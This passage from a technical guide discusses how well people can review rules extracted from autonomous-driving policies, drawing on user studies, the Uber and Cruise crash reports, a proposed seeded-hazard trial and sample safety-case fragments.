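Students had even more trouble with "until". In temporal logic, "the car keeps its speed until the next lane is free" means that the lane must eventually become free. In everyday English, the lane might never become free. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 students in 2022 misunderstood this. Translating the formula into English therefore makes it easier to read but can hide this difference in meaning.

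The errors in writing matter for any review that compares extracted rules with written requirements. If an engineer encodes "keep a gap of 1.6 seconds" without "always", the software will check the gap only at the start of the drive and report no violation if the car tailgates later.

An extracted decision tree or ordered list contains no "until" and needs no G, so these misreadings don't apply to it. Greenman and colleagues did not test whether readers keep track of rule order in a list.

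### Deciding whether to deploy a model

In the game experiments, the rules described completely and accurately what an agent could do, but rules extracted from a driving policy may be wrong. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested what happens when people approve a model on the basis of inaccurate rules. The model advised judges on whether to grant bail, and the participants were law students with some knowledge of bail decisions.

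The researchers first asked the students which information such a model must not use, and the top answers were race and gender. They then built a model that used both and extracted three sets of if-then rules from it. Each of 41 students saw either the model's real rules or one of the extracted sets, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Fidelity | Students who would deploy the model |
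|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9% |
| Extracted, with race and gender | 98.9% | 10% |
| Extracted, without race and gender | 97.3% | 70% |
| Extracted, without race and gender, with previous jail time and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

The researchers designed the last two sets to leave out race and gender. These sets still matched the model in about 98% of cases because other facts about a defendant are related to race and gender. Each group had only about ten students, but the difference between 9% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. Warning the students that the rules described correlations and not causes evidently didn't help much.

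About nine in ten students rejected the model when the forbidden conditions appeared in its rules, which is encouraging for rule-based review. People can find a fault by reading if the rules include a condition they already know should not be there. The faults in the four-rule car are harder to find because the reader has to notice that a condition is missing.

Six more students were able to ask for other views of the same bail model, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them would have deployed the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result supports letting reviewers question the policy instead of giving them a fixed list.

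A clear description can also distract people from what is unusual about a case. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated flat prices with help from a simple model. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a formula with two inputs were best at predicting the model's output. But when a flat had more bathrooms than bedrooms and the model priced it far too high, people who saw a formula were worse at correcting the mistake.

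The researchers suspected that the extra detail kept people from noticing the odd flats. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual layout, the difference almost disappeared. A reviewer focused on the thresholds in rules 1 to 4 might similarly forget to ask about a wrong-way driver.

### Explanations that exposed a fault

The most encouraging evidence comes from tests of a real car, though its explanations were not rules. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) added a layer of named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", to a neural-network planner. The planner used these concepts to score possible paths, so the probabilities shown on the dashboard were part of the decision. In tests on closed sites, the display corrected an experienced safety driver's idea of why the car acted as it did.

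In one test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed a high probability for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no stopped vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place again.

The test with a cyclist is more important for a safety review. The car stopped safely every time, but the displayed probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began switching on self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one, but a separate rule-based system had stopped the car. Anyone who judged the planner only by the car's behaviour would have missed the fault, because the clue was something missing from the display.

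To check the effect on more people, the researchers recreated the three situations from their road tests in an online study with 120 participants. One group saw the car's explanations and the other saw generic ones. Participants rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Average agreement was 3.37 in the group that saw the car's explanations and 5.46 in the group that saw generic ones, an effect size of 1.58.

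That is a large effect on a fairly easy task. The explanation gave the right cause, so participants only had to accept it rather than find a hazard themselves. The concept layer was also unreliable. In tests on recorded data, only 23% of the concepts it detected were actually present. The safety driver could investigate each suspicion by moving the car or the cone, which a reviewer with a printed list can't do.

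*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) came closer to a test with seeded hazards, which are faults that researchers plant to count how many of them people find. It used the same motorway simulator as *ADRD*. A simulated car drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, then tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to work out what triggered the change. Eight could search for video clips by describing a situation, such as a lane and a position relative to other cars. The other five could only page through a fixed series of clips chosen by software.

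Four of the eight students with the search tool identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five without it. Four of those five had included the correct trigger among their first guesses, but three of them then abandoned it for a vaguer answer. Participants in this group complained that they couldn't call up the clips they needed to test an idea.

The study is too small to show how much searching helps. Its task was also easier than a real review, because the students knew that the car had a fault and watched two clips of it happening before the final task. An assessor has to find out whether there is a fault at all. The study also used clips of behaviour rather than rules.

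### How rarely researchers test readability on people

Many papers call their rules "interpretable" without testing whether people can interpret them. In a search of papers from 2012 to 2022, Siu and colleagues found 25 that made this claim about temporal logic. Three of them cited relevant social science, and none had tested its rules on people other than its own authors.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, extended the count to explainable AI in general. Of 18,254 papers, they found 128 (0.7%) that tested an explanation on people. They searched only titles and abstracts for terms about human testing, so they will have missed some studies, but they point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%.

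Some of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many only asked participants whether an explanation was explainable. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), for instance, asked 12 people whether an explanation made sense, and 75% answered with a plain yes for both of its examples. Many of the capture-the-flag participants would probably have given the same answer about rules they were misjudging.

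Tests are scarce partly because user studies are expensive. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) gives this as one reason for measuring computing time and memory instead of people's understanding. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) counts a tree's leaves and acknowledges that only controlled user studies can show whether pruning helps readers.

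Most of the newer studies with human participants test whether people can follow an explanation. Qian and Zhao gave a decision tree for the video game Ms. Pac-Man to 30 people trained in reinforcement learning and asked them which action the tree would select. *ReShap* (2026) repeated the task with 50 people. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people predicted an agent's next move and also looked for false statements in the explanations. These skills are useful to a reviewer, but Hurley and colleagues found that people can follow a rule and still miss what is wrong with it. The same caution applies to the earlier test in which 34 readers worked out a tree's output by hand.

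*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) has a more relevant design. The researchers randomly assigned 70 people to look for the cause of an agent's mistake with or without explanations. But as in the motorway study, participants knew that something had gone wrong.

As of early December 2026, no other laboratory appears to have repeated either temporal-logic experiment. Ho Chit Siu worked on both and on the literature count, so an independent replication would be valuable. No published study appears to have tested whether safety engineers, assessors or approval authorities find seeded hazards in rules extracted from a driving policy.

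### How far the results apply to driving reviews

The game experiments are a poor basis for predicting how many hazards a professional assessor would miss. Most participants were members of the public, who spent a few minutes at most on each set of rules and earned about a dollar or two for a correct answer. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their percentages to real robots. In MIT News, however, Siu said the claim of interpretability does not hold for "anything close to practical system validation".

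Professional experience should help, but these studies did not test the relevant kind. Their experts knew formal logic, whereas safety engineers are trained to ask how things go wrong. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people who look for exceptions for a living, such as lawyers and compliance officers, might do better than logic experts.

Extra time may help less than one would expect, since the groups that drew routes spent twice as long for little gain. Colleagues help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers judges 65% of rules correctly, whether the rule is safe or unsafe, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one objects to an unsafe rule is

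1 − 0.35³ ≈ 96%.

The chance that at least one of the three reviewers objects to a safe rule is also high, at 1 − 0.65³ ≈ 73%. These false alarms may be worth accepting, since an engineer with a simulator can resolve many of them in minutes. But if all three reviewers approve rule 2 because each pictures the same harmless lane change, their errors aren't independent, and the second and third approvals add very little assurance.

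Tools are probably real reviewers' biggest advantage. The search tool in the motorway study and the extra views of the bail model both support this, though only 14 people used them. With the four-rule car, a reviewer who can place a fast car behind it and run the policy doesn't have to work out what "free" means from the rules alone.

Other differences make real reviews harder. The red agents in the games never moved, while other drivers on the road brake, accelerate and make mistakes. The trees extracted for simulated drones had thousands of leaves, whereas the longest rules in the games had 97 symbols. Unlike the temporal-logic rules, an ordered list of driving rules gives exactly one action in each situation, so the reader doesn't have to consider every plan that the rules permit. The reader still has to consider every kind of traffic the car might meet.

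The biggest difference is that the games defined exactly what counts as a loss. Given such a definition, software can search for a losing plan more thoroughly than a person can. Reviewers are most useful when nobody has written the definition, for example when they see that driving 5 metres behind a van is dangerous although no requirement forbids it. None of these experiments measured the ability to spot such hazards. People might be better at it, because they know traffic from experience, or worse, because nobody has told them what to look for.

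### The missing trial

A trial of driving rules would need qualified participants, such as safety engineers, independent assessors and staff of approval authorities. Researchers should plant the hazards in the driving policies and then extract the rules in the usual way. Planting faults only in the extracted rules would test whether people spot errors in a text, but not whether reading the rules reveals hazards in how the car drives.

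The four-rule car suggests some policies to include:

| What the policy does | What the rules show | What the trial would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Changes lane without regard to traffic behind | Rule 2, with no condition on that traffic | Whether reviewers notice a missing condition |
| Stays 5 metres behind a van at the same speed | Rule 4, with no mention of the gap | Whether they recognise a danger that no rule mentions |
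| Fails to brake for a stationary vehicle halfway into the lane | Rule 1, which promises hard braking | Whether the rules give false reassurance |
| Brakes gently when a fast car is approaching from behind | Rule 2, because the software had no predicate for that car | Whether the rules cause false alarms |

The first and last policies produce the same printed rule, so including both would show how much of the benefit comes from reading the rule and how much from being able to run the policy.

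All participants should receive the same specification, ODD and summary of test results. Half would also receive the extracted rules, with counts and fidelity scores. Half of each group would be able to run the policy in a simulator. All four resulting groups should have the same time limit. This makes the comparison fair, because reviewers without the rules can spend the time studying the test results. No participant should know how many hazards there are, and some policies should have none planted.

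For each policy, reviewers would describe any hazards in their own words, state their confidence and decide whether to approve it. The main result would be the share of planted hazards they find. The researchers should also count false alarms and approvals of dangerous policies. A policy with no planted hazard may still contain a real one, so they would have to simulate every reported hazard before calling it a false alarm.

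Someone also has to decide in advance which descriptions count as finding the hazard. *SAFARI* (2026) is a possible model. It collects hazard analyses from industrial car projects, in which certified functional-safety engineers recorded the hazardous event, the people at risk and the severity for each driving situation. Its cases concern a component fault, unwanted drive force, so a trial of driving policies would need new cases. Experts could write reference answers in the same form, and markers could compare reviewers' responses with these answers without knowing which group each reviewer was in.

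A trial like this need not be enormous. Suppose the rules raise the share of hazards found from 40% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need about

7.85 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 95

independent judgements with the rules and 95 without. If each reviewer looks for eight planted hazards, and the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, to 228. That is 29 reviewers with the rules and 29 without, or 58 in total, slightly fewer than played capture the flag. Qualified assessors are much harder to recruit than members of the public, and a reliable answer about how the rules and the simulator work together would take considerably more of them.

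The study should report its results separately for each kind of hazard, because an average could hide that the rules help reviewers find one kind but cause them to miss another. For example, reviewers with the rules might find the missing condition in rule 2 more often, but trust rule 1 so much that they no longer ask about the stationary vehicle.

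## Carrying out the review and recording it in the safety case

Until someone runs a trial like that, nobody can say what share of hazards a reading of extracted rules will catch. A developer who wants to use rules now should organise the review so that as little as possible depends on a reader noticing what is missing. No standard prescribes a procedure for this, but a workable order is:

1. Fix the claim that the rules must support.
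2. Define every predicate and measure its error rate.
3. List the hazards before reading the rules.
4. Question each rule for missing conditions, wrong order and wrong thresholds.
5. Turn each doubt into a test on the policy itself.
6. Record what remains.

### The claim and the predicates

The claim "The extracted rules show that the car is safe" is too broad to test. A usable claim for the four-rule car would be "Within its ODD, the car does not begin a lane change that would force an approaching driver to brake harder than 3 m/s²." This names one manoeuvre and one measurable outcome, so reviewers can see that they need to examine rule 2. Writing the claim before reading the rules also stops the developer from choosing a claim to fit them.

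Rule 2 depends on the predicate "free", which needs a definition and two error rates. The software may report a free lane when a vehicle is too close, or an occupied lane when there is room. The first error can cause a crash, while the second mostly causes unnecessary braking. Suppose a fleet considers 10,000 lane changes a month under rule 2, an approaching vehicle is too close in a fifth of them, and perception misses one such vehicle in 1,000. Even a correctly worded rule then produces

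10,000 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 2

dangerous lane changes a month. The engineer should measure these rates on the perception software that will run in the car, and report them separately for rain, darkness and small vehicles such as motorcycles.

PICK, a 2026 tool described by Prasad, Austen and colleagues in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, lets people judge examples because they find it hard to judge a definition in the abstract. The user describes a condition in English, and a language model writes several candidate formulas. PICK then finds concrete situations that some candidates accept and others reject, and the user says whether each situation fits the description. Each verdict counts for or against every candidate. By default, PICK eliminates a candidate after two verdicts against it and requires the winner to have at least one in its favour.

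Here is how this could work for three definitions of "free", with the automated car travelling at 25 metres per second:

| Vehicle behind in the next lane | A: nobody alongside | B: nobody within 46 metres | C: nobody would have to brake harder than 3 m/s² | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 metres back, closing at 10 m/s | Free | Not free | Not free | Not free |
| 30 metres back, same speed | Free | Not free | Free | Free |
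| 60 metres back, closing at 20 m/s | Free | Free | Not free | Not free |

Definition C uses the UN formula, which requires gaps of about 46, 25 and 100 metres in the three situations. Definitions A and B each have two verdicts against them, so only C remains. If the language model had produced only A and B, none would have remained, and the reviewer would have known that someone had to write a better definition.

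In experiments with text-matching patterns and access-control policies, Prasad and colleagues compared PICK with choosing a formula from a list, using groups of 50 people. PICK users did better on all seven tasks, and on five of them at least one version of the tool had a statistically significant advantage. On the one task with no correct candidate, only 26% of the people who chose from a list got it right, compared with 66% to 70% of PICK users.

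The researchers also gave PICK to 50 people with no assumed knowledge of temporal logic, who reached the correct formula in 56.0% of cases. People trained in the subject had got 43.3% and 44.0% right on the same problems in two earlier studies, one of them by Greenman and colleagues. The comparison somewhat overstates PICK's benefit because the trained participants had to write the formulas themselves, and PICK showed a clear advantage on only one of the three problems. The tool can help a reviewer decide what "free" should mean, but someone still has to check whether the network behaves accordingly.

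### Listing hazards before reading

Reviewers who read the rules first will tend to look for hazards in the terms the rules use. They should therefore write and date their hazard list before they read the rules, and keep later additions separate. The record will then show which hazards they found only after reading the rules, which is evidence of whether the rules helped.

For decisions, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, recommend a table that combines the true state of the surroundings, what the system believes and each action it could take. For a car closing on a lorry, such a table might look like this:

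| True state of the next lane | What the car believes | If it changes lane | If it brakes gently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast car approaching | Fast car approaching | Hazard | Safe |
| Fast car approaching | Lane clear | Hazard | Safe |
| Lane clear | Fast car approaching | Safe this time | Small risk of a rear-end collision |
| Lane clear | Lane clear | Safe | Small risk of a rear-end collision |

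The top two rows contain the same hazard with different causes. One is a bad decision, which a reviewer may notice from rule 2, and the other is a perception error, which a reviewer can't detect by reading the rules. Hawkins and colleagues leave beliefs out of the definition of a hazardous scenario because a false belief is only a possible cause. To check the list, they suggest an independent review by a qualified person or further analysis, such as simulation.

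### Questioning each rule

To look for **missing conditions**, the reviewer takes each hazard on the list and works out which rule would apply. For the four-rule car, the reviewer finds that rule 2 does not check for traffic behind the car and that rule 4 allows tailgating, and records both as doubts.

To check the **order**, the reviewer looks for situations that satisfy the conditions of two rules and asks whether the earlier rule should apply. Rules 1 and 2 overlap when the time to collision is under 2 seconds and the next lane is free. Hard braking is usually the right response, but on a slippery road the car may be unable to stop, and moving into the free lane could be the only way to avoid a collision. Moving rule 2 to the top would be worse, because the car would then attempt a lane change even with half a second left.

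Reviewers check whether each **threshold** leaves enough time for the action it triggers. Suppose the car needs 3 seconds to leave its lane. If the next lane becomes free when the time to collision is 2.5 seconds, rule 2 starts a lane change that the car can't finish before it reaches the lorry. Half a second later, the time to collision drops below 2 seconds, rule 1 takes over, and the car brakes hard while straddling two lanes.

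Whether this happens depends on whether the software still counts the lorry once the car is moving sideways, and on what the network does halfway through a lane change. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, and a reviewer can see the problem only by following the manoeuvre to its end. Reviewers should do this for every rule that starts a manoeuvre, checking which rule applies at each half-second.

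Participants in the capture-the-flag study were too ready to approve rules, so the review form shouldn't let reviewers just tick "no problem". It can ask them to describe the most dangerous situation in which each rule applies. This may not improve their judgement, since constructing examples brought no clear gain in accuracy in the follow-up experiment, but each situation they describe can become a test.

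### Two crashes in which part of the logic was readable

Accident reports give some idea of the problems reviewers could find by asking these questions. Neither of the following crashes involved extracted rules, but in both, engineers had designed the relevant responses, and parts of that design are simple enough to state in a sentence.

#### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains that the system was designed to suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to take over. Uber included this delay because it worried that false alarms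 would make the car brake violently when there was no hazard.

Under a second instruction, if the system's maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard to soften the impact.

A reviewer could have challenged both instructions on paper. The car was doing about 70 km/h, so it travelled 19 metres during the one-second delay, and the other instruction ruled out hard braking just when a crash had become unavoidable. Both also assumed that a human was ready to intervene, an assumption that has an error rate, like any predicate. The operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

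Removing the delay alone would have lowered the impact speed only modestly, because another limit controlled how quickly braking could build up. The car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres from the pedestrian, and hit her at 63 km/h. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once under the old limit of 5 m/s³ would have reduced the impact speed to about 50 to 55 km/h, and that braking at once under the 20 m/s³ limit Uber adopted after the crash would have reduced it to about 36 km/h.

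The larger failure came earlier. The sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched her label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and with each change it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. A reviewer might have objected to the rule "discard the track when the label changes" if someone had written it down, but only perception tests could have shown how often the label would change for a person pushing a bicycle.

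Uber later removed the delay, kept the tracking history and allowed for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

#### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from legal and technical reports that Cruise commissioned and released.

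A Cruise car's software misclassified a collision as a side impact, and the car moved off about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. It was following a rule that sounds responsible, "After a collision, pull over out of traffic". In the recall that followed, Cruise told NHTSA that its collision-detection software could make a car try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

A reviewer who asked for the most dangerous situation in which the rule applies could well have thought of a person under the car. But adding "unless someone is under the car" to the rule would not have been enough. The car had lost track of the pedestrian, partly because its own body hid her from the lidar sensors, and it did not recognise her legs in the side camera's images. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from the remote assistance team before moving again. That condition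 would not have depended on the car detecting her.

A comparison with written law could have revealed another problem. Before the first impact, the pedestrian had walked across the robotaxi's lane in a crosswalk. During the 2.6 seconds she took to cross it, the car accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California requires drivers who approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or do whatever else her safety requires. A rule such as "accelerate if the pedestrian should be gone by the time the car arrives" would be hard to defend under that law.

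The technical investigators found no hardware or software fault, which makes this a SOTIF problem. In both crashes, a careful reader could have found a dangerous instruction but not the misperception that helped trigger it. Reviewers should therefore ask what each rule does when its predicates are wrong, and have someone test the answer.

### Turning doubts into tests

A doubt about a rule becomes useful when an engineer can set up the situation, run the policy and see what happens. The four-rule car might produce these tests:

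| Doubt | Test on the policy | It is a hazard if |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 2 ignores traffic from behind | Lorry 35 metres ahead; car 30 metres back in the next lane; both gaps closing at 10 m/s | The car changes lane |
| Rule 1 could interrupt a lane change | The next lane becomes free at a time to collision of 2.5 seconds | The car brakes hard between lanes |
| Rule 4 allows tailgating | Van 5 metres ahead, both at 60 km/h | The car doesn't drop back |
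| Perception could miss a vehicle | The engineer hides an approaching car from the policy for one second | The car pulls out and doesn't abandon the manoeuvre |

Reviewers should write down the expected result before the run. If the network changes lane in front of the fast car, the developer must change the system. If the network brakes gently instead, the engineer needs a better predicate. Since one run proves little, the engineer should vary the speeds and distances across enough independent situations to support the failure rate the claim allows.

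Software can also propose tests. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues present one such method, LEGIBLE, in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*. LEGIBLE runs a policy for 600 episodes and mines short rules about what the policy does and avoids, keeping those that are at least 90% accurate. An engineer then supplies relations between situations, for example that a rule about one nearby vehicle should also hold for the others, and the software uses them to generalise each rule. Finally, the software forces the policy to obey the generalised rules. If the policy then earns significantly more reward, it had probably learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in related ones.

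For the four-rule car, an engineer could extend rule 1 from vehicles fully in the lane to vehicles partly in it. If forcing the car to brake hard for a stationary vehicle halfway into the lane prevents crashes and so raises the reward, the network hasn't learned to do so itself. A reader couldn't see this failure from rule 1. Someone still has to think of the relation, and some relations are wrong. For example, where the law requires overtaking on the left, a rule for moving left shouldn't carry over to moving right.

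The researchers tested LEGIBLE on five driving tasks in highway-env, the simulator used for *ADRD*. For comparison, they also enforced randomly generated rules of similar length.

| Task | Generalised rules that exposed a weakness | Random rules that did | Reward without rules | Reward with the selected rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 5% | 14% | 42 | 110 |
| Motorway, fast version | 12% | 20% | 48 | 194 |
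| Merging | 16% | 24% | 24 | 29 |
| Intersection | 12% | 0% | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Roundabout | 11% | 6% | 361 | 777 |

Random rules exposed more weaknesses than the generalised rules in three of the five tasks. Because the significance threshold was 5%, chance could also explain much of the 5% on the motorway task. The generalised rules did better in the video game Pac-Man, and they also point to a cause, since each set comes from one known rule and a known relation. For driving, a developer short of time might reasonably try random rules as well.

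Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci report large gains in reward in *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, but the policies were far from fully trained. Doubling the training without any rules raised the motorway reward from 42 to 69. The paper also defines a weakness by reward, so its method can't reveal tailgating if the reward doesn't penalise it. The method has so far worked with discrete actions, such as "change lane". A policy that controls steering and braking forces would need continuous actions, which the paper lists as a future extension.

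### Estimating how many hazards the reviewers missed

Two reviewers who work separately can provide a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose Anna finds 12 hazards, Ben finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16. Ben found 6 of Anna's 12, or half. If he also found half of all the hazards, his 10 imply a total of 20:

total ≈ 12 × 10 / 6 = 20,

so about 4 remain unfound. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

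The estimate assumes that Anna and Ben studied the same material without influencing each other, that every entry is a real hazard, and that someone has correctly matched the entries that describe the same hazard. It also assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find, which is almost certainly false. Suppose there are 30 hazards. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each of the 10 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 20 subtle ones. On average, each reviewer finds 10 hazards, with 6.6 in common. The formula gives a total of about 15, half the true number.

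Errors of this kind usually make the estimate too low, because both reviewers find the obvious hazards and miss the same subtle ones. The calculation also leaves out any hazard that nobody could find from the material. Because the numbers are small, a difference of one hazard can change the result noticeably. If the reviewers had shared 5 hazards instead of 6, the estimate would be 24, with 7 unfound. An estimate of about 4 unfound hazards is a reason to keep looking, and even an estimate of zero would not justify ending the search.

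An engineer can check the estimate of 20 hazards by seeding known hazards in copies of the policy, as in the proposed trial, and mixing the rules extracted from these copies with the real material without telling the reviewers. If Anna and Ben together find 7 of 10 seeded hazards, their joint detection rate is about 70%, and the 16 real hazards they found suggest a total of 16 / 0.7 ≈ 23, which is close to the first estimate. If they find only 4, the total is more like 40, and the first estimate was much too low.

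This check is also rough, because finding 7 of 10 planted faults is compatible with a true detection rate of about 35% to 93%. The developer learns little from the result if the planted faults are easier to spot than real ones. At least some of the planted faults should be missing conditions.

### A sample safety-case fragment

The safety case needs a claim about the extracted rules that is separate from the claim about the car. Ward and Habli's 2020 argument pattern for interpretability is a useful guide for this claim, which should cover whether the developer has used the right method and format of explanation for the right audience, in the right setting and at the right time. This would support using the rules in the review, but it wouldn't show that the car is safe. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) similarly concludes that explanations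 of medical systems are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves.

The fragment below uses invented results and follows the layout of claims, arguments and evidence in Lee, Zhu and colleagues' *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). It assumes that reviewers found the fault in rule 2 in version 6 of the system, and that the developer then added a check in version 7 for traffic approaching from behind.

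| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main claim | On dry motorways within the ODD, version 7 does not begin a lane change that would force an approaching driver to brake harder than 3 m/s². |
| Argument | The new check blocks such lane changes. Tests on the complete system show that it works, and perception tests show how often it receives wrong information. |
| Evidence | No violations in 3,000 independent simulated approaches (95% upper bound 0.1%). No violations in 40 runs on a test track. Perception missed 3 of 3,000 approaching vehicles in road recordings (95% upper bound 0.26%). |
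| Supporting claim | The extracted rules are suitable for finding hazards in version 7's lane changes. |
| Method and format | A list of four rules, with a count beside each, extracted from version 7. All ten repeat extractions produced the same list. |
| Audience, setting and time | Two safety engineers read the rules separately before release, each with a simulator that runs version 7. |
| Evidence | No disagreement with version 7 in 300 independent approaches (95% upper bound 1%). The engineers found 7 of 10 seeded hazards. |
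| Assumptions | The road is dry. Approaching drivers begin to brake within 0.4 seconds. The rear sensors reach at least 96 metres. |

The fragment also needs a record of doubts, which specialists call defeaters. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, describe a format for recording what is wrong, where it affects the safety case and why it matters.

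| What | Where | Why | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception may miss motorcycles | Perception evidence | Only 12 of the 3,000 recorded vehicles were motorcycles | Open: collect more recordings |
| Approaching drivers may react late | Assumption of 0.4 seconds | A driver who takes 1.5 seconds and is closing at 20 m/s ends up 3 metres behind the car | Open: require a larger gap at high closing speeds |
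| Hard braking could interrupt a lane change | Rules 1 and 2 | The car would stop across two lanes | Closed: it did not happen in 300 runs |
| Reviewers have probably missed hazards | Hazard list | They found 16 of an estimated 20 | Open: add a third reviewer |

The figure of 3 metres comes from the UN formula, whose required gap leaves 25 metres between the cars at the end if the driver reacts on time. Reacting 1.1 seconds later uses up 11 of those metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s, and 22 at 20 m/s, leaving 3. The main claim may still be literally true, since it concerns how hard the driver would have to brake after a prompt reaction, but few assessors would be happy with a 3-metre margin. An assessor should not yet accept the case for lane changes while this and the motorcycle problem are unresolved.

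Vague entries are hard to resolve. In an adaptive cruise control example from Rohlinger and colleagues, a language model generated the objection that the effectiveness of a "black box" sensing system was uncertain. The objection received no credit for identifying where the problem lay. Two safety experts who rated the reasons given in 75 doubts about that system agreed on only 42, no better than chance. Wherever possible, a doubt should be closed by a test result or a design change, not by one person's opinion that it is unimportant.

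#### When to reject the rules as evidence

An assessor should refuse to count extracted rules as evidence if any of the following holds:

- The rules come from an earlier version of the policy, or from a version without the filters and checks that run in the car.
- The developer gives a single fidelity score, without results for the hazardous situations that the claim concerns.
- Someone adjusted the rules to perform better after extracting them, and did not compare them with the policy again.
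- A predicate has no definition, or its error rate is unknown.
- Repeated extraction produces rules with different actions or substantially different thresholds.
- Reviewers saw only a selection of the rules, and nobody measured how well that selection matches the policy.
- Neither the reviewers nor an independent tester could run the policy in situations of their own choosing.

If reviewers miss most of the seeded hazards, the rules may still be accurate, but the reviewers' approval should not count as evidence. The developer can try a different format, better-prepared reviewers or more time with the simulator, and then repeat the exercise with new seeded hazards.

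Rejecting the rules does not show that the car is dangerous, because the tests in the sample fragment, if sound, support the main claim without them. A hazard that someone found by reading the rules stays on the list, even if the assessor rejects them, until a test on the policy settles whether the hazard is real.
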